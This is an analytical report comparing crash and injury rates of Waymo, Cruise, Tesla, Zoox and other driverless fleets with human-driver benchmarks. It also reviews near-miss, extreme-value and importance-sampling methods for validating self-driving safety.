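Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 fall into these main types.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
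| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (drawn into a collision between others) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, and nearly half of those, 389, would have happened at intersections. Intersections also account for almost two-thirds of the crashes it says its cars avoided in which an airbag would have deployed.

The IIHS data show a smaller advantage at intersections. T-bone and angle crashes were Waymo's most common type, accounting for 23 of the 64 crashes, and their rate was 61 percent below the human rate (confidence interval 41 to 74 percent). The categories do not match exactly, since cars can also collide at an angle away from an intersection. Severity probably explains more of the difference, because the IIHS count includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

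Jang's data suggest how a fleet could reduce injuries at junctions more than it reduces crashes. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the automated car was stationary at impact in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven cars in the same position. A collision is usually less violent when one of the cars has already stopped, but Jang did not test whether this explains the difference in injuries.

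Jang's main question in the November 2026 study was how likely a crash is to be of a certain type, given that one has happened. Answering it doesn't require mileage data, so the study could include every company that files federal reports. Jang assembled 2,450 crashes, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers was available. A language model sorted the companies' accounts into the federal crash types. Jang then compared only the driverless crashes with the human sample and accepted a difference only if it held under every definition of a reportable crash.

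Two types of crash made up a smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In a narrower sample that was almost entirely Waymo, the ranges were 0.09 to 0.32 for turning crashes and 0.16 to 0.42 for single-vehicle crashes.

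Crash-type shares don't measure crash rates, but they can be combined with the IIHS rate ratio of 0.32. The narrower sample then implies 90 to 97 percent fewer turning crashes per mile than human drivers, and 87 to 95 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. These estimates are rough because Jang's human sample is national and the two studies define reportable crashes differently. They still agree well with Waymo's own figures and with the 85 percent reduction in single-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues found.

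The single-vehicle result is more secure than the result for turns across a path. Jang could check the model's single-vehicle output against a field on the federal form, and the model's mistakes had made the automated cars look worse. The form has no field for turns across a path. A cruder test, counting every crash that involved a left turn or U-turn, still favoured the automated cars over the original human sample, but not after Jang reweighted that sample to resemble the automated cars' driving conditions.

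Jang also measured how much towing robotaxis after minor crashes distorts the data. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one standing still. If any tow is treated as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes would appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the sample.

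An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) seems to contradict the result on turning. They found accidents about twice as likely for automated vehicles as for human drivers when turning, and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. But they grouped driver-assistance systems with Level 4 cars, and estimated the odds of an accident in matched conditions rather than comparing the mix of accident types. Jang did not try to reconcile the two results.

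Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. In the IIHS data, other drivers hit its cars from behind 0.6 times as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 1.03.

Critics suspect that robotaxis provoke these crashes by braking for no reason. If Waymo's cars do brake needlessly, it has not happened often enough to make other drivers hit them more than they hit each other. Jang also looked for signs of needless braking and saw none, because automated cars were stationary at impact in 52 percent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. That test is weak and the crash rate is better evidence, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving, so needless braking could produce the same pattern.

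The reductions are also small, and not statistically significant, for airbag deployments in head-on crashes (9 against an expected 13) and in secondary crashes (19 against 30). In both types, another vehicle often comes at the car with little warning, which limits how much good driving can help.

### Why San Francisco's figures disagree

Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Both rates count vehicles in crashes on surface streets. Scanlon and colleagues' benchmarks for 2022 provide the intermediate steps between the two rates.

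| Human injury crashes in San Francisco | Per million miles | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police-reported, 2022 to 2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.27 | |
| San Francisco County only, police-reported, 2022 | 3.98 | × 3.1 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | × 1.5 |
| Waymo's current benchmark, weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 | × 1.15 |

The biggest factor in the threefold jump is the area covered. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars at the time drove roughly within San Francisco County. In 2022 the county's surface streets carried about a tenth of the urban area's non-freeway miles but had about 30 percent of its vehicles in injury crashes. Some of the jump has other causes, such as the IIHS figure's inclusion of trucks and motorcycles. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge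 the mismatch but consider the wider area a reasonable comparison. The county rate is the better benchmark for a fleet that stayed in the city.

Waymo's method should correct the human crash figures for unreported crashes, because Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes, including many that police would never record. The IIHS method should not include this correction, because Teoh and colleagues had already removed such cases from Waymo's record.

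Weighting by location now raises San Francisco's injury benchmark by only about 15 percent. In mid-2024, Chen and colleagues found an increase of 38 percent, which would give a benchmark of about 8.0. The increase has probably shrunk because Waymo has expanded to parts of the Bay Area where people crash less, although newer data on human drivers could also have changed it.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers. In the same data, its injury crash rate was about 75 percent lower. The overall reduction is smaller largely because California's records leave out many crashes that only damaged property. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crashes recorded in the San Francisco area, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. If the true share in San Francisco were also 29 percent, the human rate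 would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles instead of 2.40, and Waymo's overall reduction would be about 65 percent. Using the human crash rate for the county instead of the whole urban area would make the reduction larger still.

Even the 35 percent reduction is uncertain, because Waymo drove most of its San Francisco miles in 2024, when the federal mileage estimate jumped. Weighting the human rate by the years in which Waymo drove gives a reduction of 27 percent, and replacing the 2024 mileage estimate with the 2023 one gives 41 percent.

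The gap is small for crashes of any severity. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco and 15.5 for Uber's drivers. Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, and the Uber count is probably incomplete, so the comparison is weak evidence about minor crashes.

The size of Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes across all cities depends a good deal on San Francisco. The Bay Area has 30 percent of the company's driverless miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes that it expects of human drivers. If the county's police-reported rate of 3.98 replaced the 6.71 that Waymo uses, the reduction would be 77 percent. With the IIHS figure of 1.27, which is clearly too low for this purpose, it would be 68 percent. Leaving out San Francisco gives 73 percent.

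### Austin and the cyclists

Austin was the only city where the IIHS study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, at 3.60 crashes per million miles against 3.48. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 expected from its benchmark.

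Cyclists were the other apparent exception in the IIHS data, with three crashes, a rate 19 percent above human drivers' rate. In Waymo's latest data, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Chance doesn't fully explain the difference, because if the cars had 86 percent fewer crashes with cyclists than the IIHS benchmark, they would have three or more in 50 million miles less than 1 percent of the time.

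Most of the disagreement is again about how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles of human driving, almost five times the IIHS benchmark of 0.05. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists at compatible rates in the two studies. At the rate in the latest data, the chance of three or more such crashes in 50 million miles would be nearly one in four. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the true human rate because it is weighted towards the districts where its cars drive, but that rate is uncertain enough that the 86 percent figure deserves less trust than the one for intersections.

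### The main objections

Critics object that Waymo's employees wrote most of these studies. The company replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that it publishes its mileage, the identifiers of the crash reports it counts and the data behind its benchmarks. Anyone can therefore check the calculations, but not the mileage and crash reports in the same way, because these come from Waymo even in the IIHS study.

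Waymo's data could easily contain small distortions, since a company's account of a collision will tend to favor its own car. A distortion large enough to erase its advantage in injury crashes is much less plausible. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold or failed to report about 840 crashes in which someone claimed to be hurt. Federal law requires it to report nearly all of those crashes, and the injured people would have good reason to speak up.

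The IIHS result is especially useful because the institute does not depend on Waymo for its funding. But the field is small, and two of the three IIHS authors worked on the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers. Waymo's website also quotes David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, praising the company's openness.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The federal mileage estimates do not separate roads by speed limit, so nobody can compare the two groups' crash rates on roads with the same limit. Waymo's weighting by district partly accounts for this, but its cars may still drive more on the quieter roads within each district.

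The IIHS data allow a rough test of this objection. Removing all human crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, while keeping the miles driven on those roads, lowers the human crash rate by more than any fair adjustment for such roads would. Waymo's rate is still 61 percent lower. If the 24 percent of human crashes that have no recorded speed limit are also removed, Waymo's rate is about 44 percent lower. The objection is stronger for deaths and serious injuries, because those depend heavily on speed.

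The human benchmark has been criticized for including drunk and distracted drivers, but this matters more for some types of crash than others. Careful drivers rarely hit a tree, so much of Waymo's advantage in single-vehicle crashes is over less careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers never had single-vehicle crashes and had half the average number of injury crashes at intersections. Over 271.3 million miles, they would have about 750 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for average drivers. Waymo's cars had 183, which is 76 percent fewer than the careful drivers.

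## Cruise, Tesla and other fleets with few or unpublished miles

Waymo's record is a poor guide to how safely other companies' cars drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other driverless fleets, which they could not check because no other company had released enough mileage data. Outsiders assessing those fleets have to rely on crash lists, rough mileage estimates, or the companies' own summaries.

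### Cruise's crashes without Cruise's miles

Cruise ran driverless cars, mostly in San Francisco, until October 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023. They compared these with Waymo's 64.

| Share of driverless, possibly police-reportable crashes | Cruise (41) | Waymo (64) |
|---|---|---|
| T-bone | 29% | 17% |
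| Front to rear | 17% | 30% |
| Backing | 12% | 2% |
| Automated car was stationary | 32% | 44% |
| Automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor | 22% | 16% |

Every row seems to favour Waymo, but the numbers are small and the fleets' crashes happened on different kinds of streets. A careful fleet's remaining crashes should mostly involve others hitting its stationary cars, and Waymo's mix looks more like that. If the two fleets had the same underlying mix, though, a gap as large as the one in T-bone crashes would appear about one time in seven. Only the gap in backing crashes (five against one) would be unusual, at about 3 percent, and one such gap is unsurprising among a dozen crash types. Nearly nine in ten of Cruise's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about half of Waymo's.

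These shares can't show which fleet crashed more often per mile, but we can work out how many miles Cruise would have needed to match human drivers. Cruise had 32 of the 41 crashes in San Francisco. Human drivers would have had 32 crashes in about 12 million miles at the 2023 rate that Teoh and colleagues give for the whole urban area (2.72 per million miles), or in about 5.5 million miles at the rate that Scanlon and colleagues give for the county's surface streets (5.86 per million). If Cruise drove 8 million miles in the city, it had 4 crashes per million miles, which is worse than the first human rate and better than the second.

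Chen and Shladover's comparison of Cruise's cars with Uber's drivers doesn't establish which group was safer, because minor crashes were probably reported differently for the two groups.

### The October 2023 crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company stopped driverless operation everywhere. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA, which had found that the company failed to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

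One severe crash is very weak evidence of a fleet's crash rate. Suppose a fleet has driven 5 million miles and had one serious-injury crash. Its rate is 0.2 per million miles, almost the same as the 0.21 that Waymo estimates for human drivers. But the 95 percent interval for a single event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005 to 1.1 per million miles, or from about one-fortieth of the human rate to five times it.

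A record that ends because of a crash is also biased. If a fleet drives until its second serious crash and then shuts down, dividing two by its mileage gives, on average, twice the true rate. The record always includes that crash but not the crash-free miles that might have followed it.

The crash was much better evidence of a fault. After hitting a person, the car started moving again without establishing where that person was, and other cars running the same software would probably have done the same in that situation. Engineers can tell that this needs fixing without knowing the crash rate.

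Outside researchers depend on companies' own accounts to judge how severe a crash was and who contributed to it. After NHTSA found Cruise's account of its worst crash incomplete, there was good reason to doubt the company's accounts of its other crashes.

### Tesla's first 14 crashes

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the rate Tesla gives for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Gioino also cites a federal figure of one crash every 500,000 miles,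 which would make the robotaxis' crash rate more than eight times as high.

The mileage is uncertain. Gioino estimates that the fleet drove about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, while the news site Electrek estimates about 500,000 for the same month, based on a chart in Tesla's earnings report.

The larger problem is that the 14 crashes include contacts that few human drivers would report to anyone. In one, a Tesla backed into something at 1 mph. In another, a stopped Tesla and a bus collided. The figure of one crash per 500,000 miles also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles, as the comparison requires, gives about one per 300,000 miles.

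Teoh and colleagues judged 22 percent of reported contacts to be possibly worth reporting to the police. Applying that share to Tesla gives a rough estimate of three. That is probably too few, because Tesla's service opened just after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many of the lightest contacts. If the new rule removed every trivial bump to a stationary car, the share would be about 43 percent, or six crashes. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets, or about 2.8 over 800,000 miles. So the fleet may have matched human drivers or crashed about twice as often. Even six crashes would be weak evidence that it was worse, since drivers who average 2.8 would have six or more about 6 percent of the time.

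But the employees aboard presumably prevented some crashes, which would make the software look safer than it is. So we can't safely conclude that the software is four times worse than a person or as good as one.

Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision with an SUV, at 2 mph, as property damage only, and later updated the report to show that someone had gone to hospital. Until the spring of 2026 it also withheld every crash narrative as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that, according to the newly released narratives, a remote operator rather than the software had been driving in two of the crashes. In one, the car went up a curb into a metal fence, and in the other it hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

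### Three million miles without an injury

Tesla began running cars with no employee aboard on January 22, 2026. At first it moved the safety monitors to a chase car, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, so they followed the cars for some of the early driverless miles. In October it published a Robotaxi Safety Report covering the period to October 18. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarizes the report, which gives a total of 3.11 million driverless miles, 2.12 million of them in Austin and most of the rest in Dallas and Houston.

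| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collisions with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

On its face, the first row is strong evidence that Tesla's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers. By the rule of three, which gives the highest rate compatible with no events, Tesla's rate is below 0.96 per million miles. That would be at least 70 percent lower than Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, which is 3.25.

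The last row is almost no evidence of safety, since human drivers would probably have hit no pedestrian or cyclist over that distance either. The same goes for serious injuries. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about half a crash over Tesla's distance. Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate was no higher than the benchmark.

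### What the zero leaves out

Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi was involved in the first contact of the collision. As an example of what this excludes, Tesla describes a crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, and in 23 of its 183 injury crashes the Waymo was not involved in the first contact.

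It isn't clear how much else the rule removes. If it excludes only secondary crashes, applying it to Waymo would cut its count by about an eighth. If it also excludes crashes in which someone else ran into the robotaxi, the cut would be far larger, since Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Tesla's human estimate may not follow the same rule. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news report, says the comparison uses data from local police and crash investigations, which normally include both drivers. Each two-car collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so a matching human estimate might be nearer 4.5 than 9.1. Even then, human drivers would have no such crashes only about 1 percent of the time.

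A second case may belong in the count. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from September 2026 in which a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph. One of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care. The summary doesn't mention whether a monitor was aboard. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter openly critical of Tesla, counts one driverless crash with hospital treatment up to the end of September, which may be the Dallas crash.

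By Waymo's counting method, Tesla has had perhaps one or two injury crashes. The next table compares those counts with two injury-crash rates for human drivers in Austin. The higher rate is Waymo's benchmark, which includes an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives. The lower is the rate of police-reported injury crashes that Teoh and colleagues found for the whole urban area.

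| Injury crashes in 3.11 million miles | Upper limit on Tesla's rate, per million miles | Chance of so few at 3.25 | Chance of so few at 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | under 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.04% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.3% | 18% |

Tesla's advantage over Waymo's benchmark would still be statistically significant if its cars had two injury crashes, but a single one would end its significance against the lower benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is the better match for a count that includes every injury a rider alleges, so the record suggests that Tesla's driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers. The size of the difference is much less certain than Tesla's count of zero implies.

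### Whether the benchmark fits Tesla's driving

Neither benchmark was designed for the streets Tesla uses. Almost a third of its driverless miles were outside Austin, and Tesla chose its service zones in each city. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the service stopped at 10 p.m., before the most dangerous hours, though it had run until 2 a.m. for much of the previous year. About 28 percent of the miles were at night and under 4 percent were in rain. The mileage total excludes the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla must still keep a person at the wheel, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

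Low crash speeds are poor evidence that Tesla's robotaxi service is limited to slow streets and parking lots, though it may well be. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) draws that conclusion from the median speed of 1 mph before a crash in Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports. Most contacts with a cautious car happen when it is barely moving, whatever the speed limit. In the IIHS sample, which covers Waymo, Cruise and others, more than half the automated cars were stationary at the time of the crash, so the median speed was zero. Only about 5 percent were doing 25 mph or more.

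Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles exclude driving with monitors, as well as tests of versions of the Cybercab, its new two-seat robotaxi, that have a steering wheel. In September 2026 those test cars had four crashes, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia and two with minor injuries. Tesla is right to leave these tests out of a driverless crash rate, because it excludes both the crashes and the miles. But as a result, the driverless record contains no highway driving, where collisions are most violent.

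The driverless miles also include some that a person drove remotely. Tesla says its totals cover crashes in which a remote operator had taken control. Motorhead found five such crashes, three of them since the monitors left the cars. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the moment of a crash. Handing a stuck car to a remote driver may be sensible, but it means that Tesla's rate reflects both the software and its operators, and Tesla has not published how many miles the operators drove.

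### Reading the trend in Tesla's reports

By the end of September, Tesla had reported 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about 12 per million. That is more than three times the 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles for Austin's human drivers, but Tesla's count, as with its first 14 crashes, includes some that would not have been worth reporting to the police. Using the same shares as for those 14, between 5 and 10 of the 24 would have been worth reporting, compared with 7 for human drivers over the same distance.

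Waymo is a closer comparison, because it and Tesla report under the same federal order. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 contacts on public roads in about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, or 7.4 per million, under the older and stricter rule. Tesla's higher rate is a reason for concern, but at least two of its contacts were in parking lots, which the Waymo figure excludes, and Waymo's cars had driven far more miles by then.

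Motorhead describes a surge in Tesla's driverless crashes, from an average of three a month from May to July to nine in August and six in September, but the rate per mile seems to have fallen. In late July, Tesla's artificial intelligence chief claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), and Teslarati reports that the fleet passed a million on about September 3. That makes roughly 20 crashes per million miles up to the end of July, 16 in August and 6 in September. The counts are small, and late reports could still raise the September figure. The July claim depended heavily on what counted as "notable", since the federal file later listed nine driverless crashes for May to July.

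The newest total, the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced on December 2, is harder to use because, as Kothari noted, it may include supervised driving. Tesla's live counter showed 3.64 million driverless miles on October 25, up about half a million in a week. The fleet would have had to average more than twice that pace to reach 10 million driverless miles by December 2. It was growing fast enough for this to be possible, but a crash rate based on the 10 million miles would be unreliable until Tesla explains the figure.

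In October, NHTSA was examining complaints that Tesla's robotaxis had exceeded speed limits near schools. Crash counts would also miss these reported incidents, in which no one was hurt.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla has far more mileage from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the Level 2 system in its customers' cars, which had covered more than 10 billion miles by October 2026. The company advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. That figure is for cars whose drivers can correct the system, so it doesn't show how safe a car would be with nobody at the wheel.

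The mix of roads also affects crash rates. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 on other roads, and they drive a third of their miles on highways, so their overall rate is 3. A driver-assistance system that is exactly as safe on each kind of road, but drives 64 percent of its miles on highways, has an overall rate of 2.08, which makes it look 31 percent safer than the human drivers.

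The 64 percent highway share in the invented example is a real figure. According to Motorhead, city driving made up the other 36 percent of the system's miles in Tesla's November 2025 report, and 42 percent in its October 2026 report. In the example, that shift alone would raise the crash rate by about 9 percent. Harder roads could therefore explain some of the deterioration that Motorhead finds in Tesla's figures, but probably not all of it, because highway crashes with airbag deployments also rose, by 160 percent in a year.

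Tesla accounts for the mix of roads by reporting highway and non-highway figures separately, but it has to estimate the human crash rates for each. According to its notes on method, it starts with a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and divides national mileage by the number of vehicles involved. The sample has no matching split by road type, so Tesla applies the ratio of highway to other crashes among its own manually driven cars to the whole country. It estimates minor collisions in the same way. If Tesla owners' crashes are split differently between road types than other drivers' are, both benchmarks are inaccurate.

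Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the better comparison, and they are better in one respect, because the cars and the sensors that detect crashes are the same on both sides. Tesla also counts crashes that happen shortly after the system disengages, so a disengagement just before impact doesn't remove a crash from the count. But drivers choose when to turn the system on, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of those choices. Tesla also doesn't publish injury rates. It collects the data automatically from the cars and uses airbag deployments as a stand-in for severity, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

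### Zoox, Chinese operators and trucks

Zoox files its crashes under the federal order but doesn't publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues' data included 53 Zoox crashes, mostly very light, of which 10 were possibly police-reportable. That 19 percent share is almost the same as Waymo's, but it shows only that the two companies report a similar mix of minor and more serious crashes. Zoox would have matched the study's average human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles if it had driven about 2.5 million miles in those years. Because there were only 10 crashes, the uncertainty from chance puts that break-even mileage between about 1.2 million and 4.5 million.

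Chinese operators such as Baidu do most of their driving in China, where the US order doesn't apply. The federal database therefore has no crashes to compare with the mileage they announce, and their safety claims rely on the companies' own counts.

Driverless trucks in the United States fall under the order, but they need a different human benchmark. They drive mainly on freeways, which the IIHS study and Waymo's main comparisons exclude, and Waymo's benchmark also omits heavy trucks. The crashes that matter most are fatal ones, and at the national rate of 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a truck fleet would have to drive about 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than average.

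## Near misses, simulation and other ways to need fewer miles

A truck operator that needs 150 million miles without a fatal crash can't wait for that record before judging its software, and neither can a robotaxi company with 3 million miles. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each mile. They count near misses, which are much more common than crashes. They also stage rare hazards in simulation or on a test track, and run the software through reconstructions of human drivers' crashes.

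*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods of this kind and concludes that none of them can fully replace road testing. The parts supplier Continental paid for the review and employed two of its authors. The conclusion deserves some weight because it goes against Continental's interest, since shorter tests would save the company money.

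### Time to collision and hard braking

A surrogate safety measure is a frequent event that researchers use to estimate the rate of a rare one. The best known is time to collision, which dates from 1971:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car doing 30 mph that is 20 metres behind a stopped car has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Researchers take the smallest value in each encounter and count the encounter as a near miss if that value is below a threshold, often 1.5 seconds. The measure misses some dangerous situations, such as one car following another five metres behind when both are doing 70 mph. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. Where paths cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there.

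Hard braking is simpler to record because it doesn't require knowing where other road users are. It means slowing faster than a set rate, such as half the acceleration of gravity (0.5 g), or about 11 mph every second. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines whether stretches of road with more hard braking also have more crashes, which could help a road agency decide where to look for problems. Even a strong link between places would not show that a car that seldom brakes hard is safe. The car may brake gently because it detected a hazard early, or not at all because it never recognised the hazard, and Uber's test car in Tempe did not brake hard before it hit the pedestrian.

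### From near misses to a crash rate

Estimating crashes from near misses requires an assumption about how often near misses become crashes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record, provides one. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes fitting the tail of the near-miss distribution and extending it to the point of collision.

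In the version called peaks over threshold, the researcher collects every encounter that falls below the threshold and measures how far below it went. The chance that such an encounter ends in contact is then

P(crash, given a near miss) = (1 + ξ × d ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

where d is the distance from the threshold to contact, here 1.5 seconds. The scale σ describes how far below the threshold the near misses typically go, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the most severe ones thin out. The researcher estimates both from the near misses alone, so the method can produce a crash rate for a fleet that has never crashed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this version to predict crash frequency from simulated traffic.

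Suppose a fleet has 2,000 near misses in a million miles, and their distribution has a scale parameter of 0.3 seconds. The predicted crash rate depends heavily on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 13.5 |
| −0.05 | 0.32% | 6.3 |
| −0.10 | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

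If the best estimate of the shape is −0.10, the fleet should have about two crashes per million miles. With 2,000 near misses, that prediction is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 either way because of chance. Counting crashes would take about 2.6 million miles to be as precise, so the near-miss method cuts the driving by a little more than half. The reduction grows as crashes become rarer relative to near misses, which is why the method appeals to people estimating deaths.

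All this holds only if the curve has the right form beyond the last data point, where nobody can check it. In the bottom row of the table, the fitted curve stops at the moment of contact, so the model gives crashes a probability of zero.

Tests on human driving are encouraging. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others, who applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving. The resulting collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a conventional test. But they depended heavily on the measure of closeness and on choices made in the fitting, so a company could try several reasonable measures and publish the one that made its cars look safest.

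### Whether the link holds for a machine

Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used sensor recordings that Waymo has released from its cars, covering six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. For each pair of vehicles, they computed a time to collision that allows for steering as well as braking, took the worst moment in each 20-second stretch, and fitted extreme value models to those moments. Letting the models vary with the vehicles' speed and braking improved a standard score of fit by 6 to 11 percent.

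That score measures how well the models describe the near misses, not whether they predict crashes. The models also estimate risk for the traffic on those roads, not for Waymo's software. Later work by the same group extends the method to whole road corridors.

Waymo has the data to check the models directly. It could fit them to its cars' near misses, predict the number of crashes in which an airbag deploys, and compare the prediction with the 80 such crashes it had by June 2026. With 80 crashes, the comparison could reveal a prediction that is wrong by much more than a fifth. A rougher check may also be possible in California, which now requires companies that test there to report hard braking every month. With mileage and crash reports from the same fleets, researchers could see whether fleets that brake hard more often also crash more often.

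Until someone tests the link between near misses and crashes in self-driving cars, there are reasons to doubt that the relationship measured in human drivers carries over. The theory treats a crash as the extreme end of a continuous range of close calls. That is plausible for people, who often react a little late and occasionally much too late. Software may instead keep a wide margin from every vehicle it recognises but hit a misclassified object at full speed, with no increasingly close calls beforehand.

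Automated cars seem to keep wider margins. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), which draws on Waymo and Lyft recordings, finds that they leave more room than human drivers when following a human-driven car through a junction. Human drivers treat automated cars about as aggressively as they treat each other, so an automated fleet's near misses reflect both its own driving and other people's. Of Waymo's 80 airbag crashes, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, in which the Waymo is usually the car in front. Near misses of that kind depend mostly on how attentive the drivers behind are.

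Even the definition of a near miss may depend on the driver. *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets the threshold at 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.5 seconds for automated cars, on the grounds that automated cars react faster. That may be fair if they do react faster, but it also builds the assumption that they are safer into the count. In the invented fleet above, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds cuts the near misses from 2,000 to about 35 without any change in the driving.

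### Staging rare hazards more often

Counting near misses leaves the traffic as it is. Importance sampling changes the traffic, so that the car meets rare hazards far more often than it would on the road, and then corrects for having done so. The corrected estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ outcomeᵢ × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, xᵢ is the situation in test i, and the outcome is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it did not. The natural probability of the situation is p, and its probability in the test is q. A crash in a situation that the tester made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

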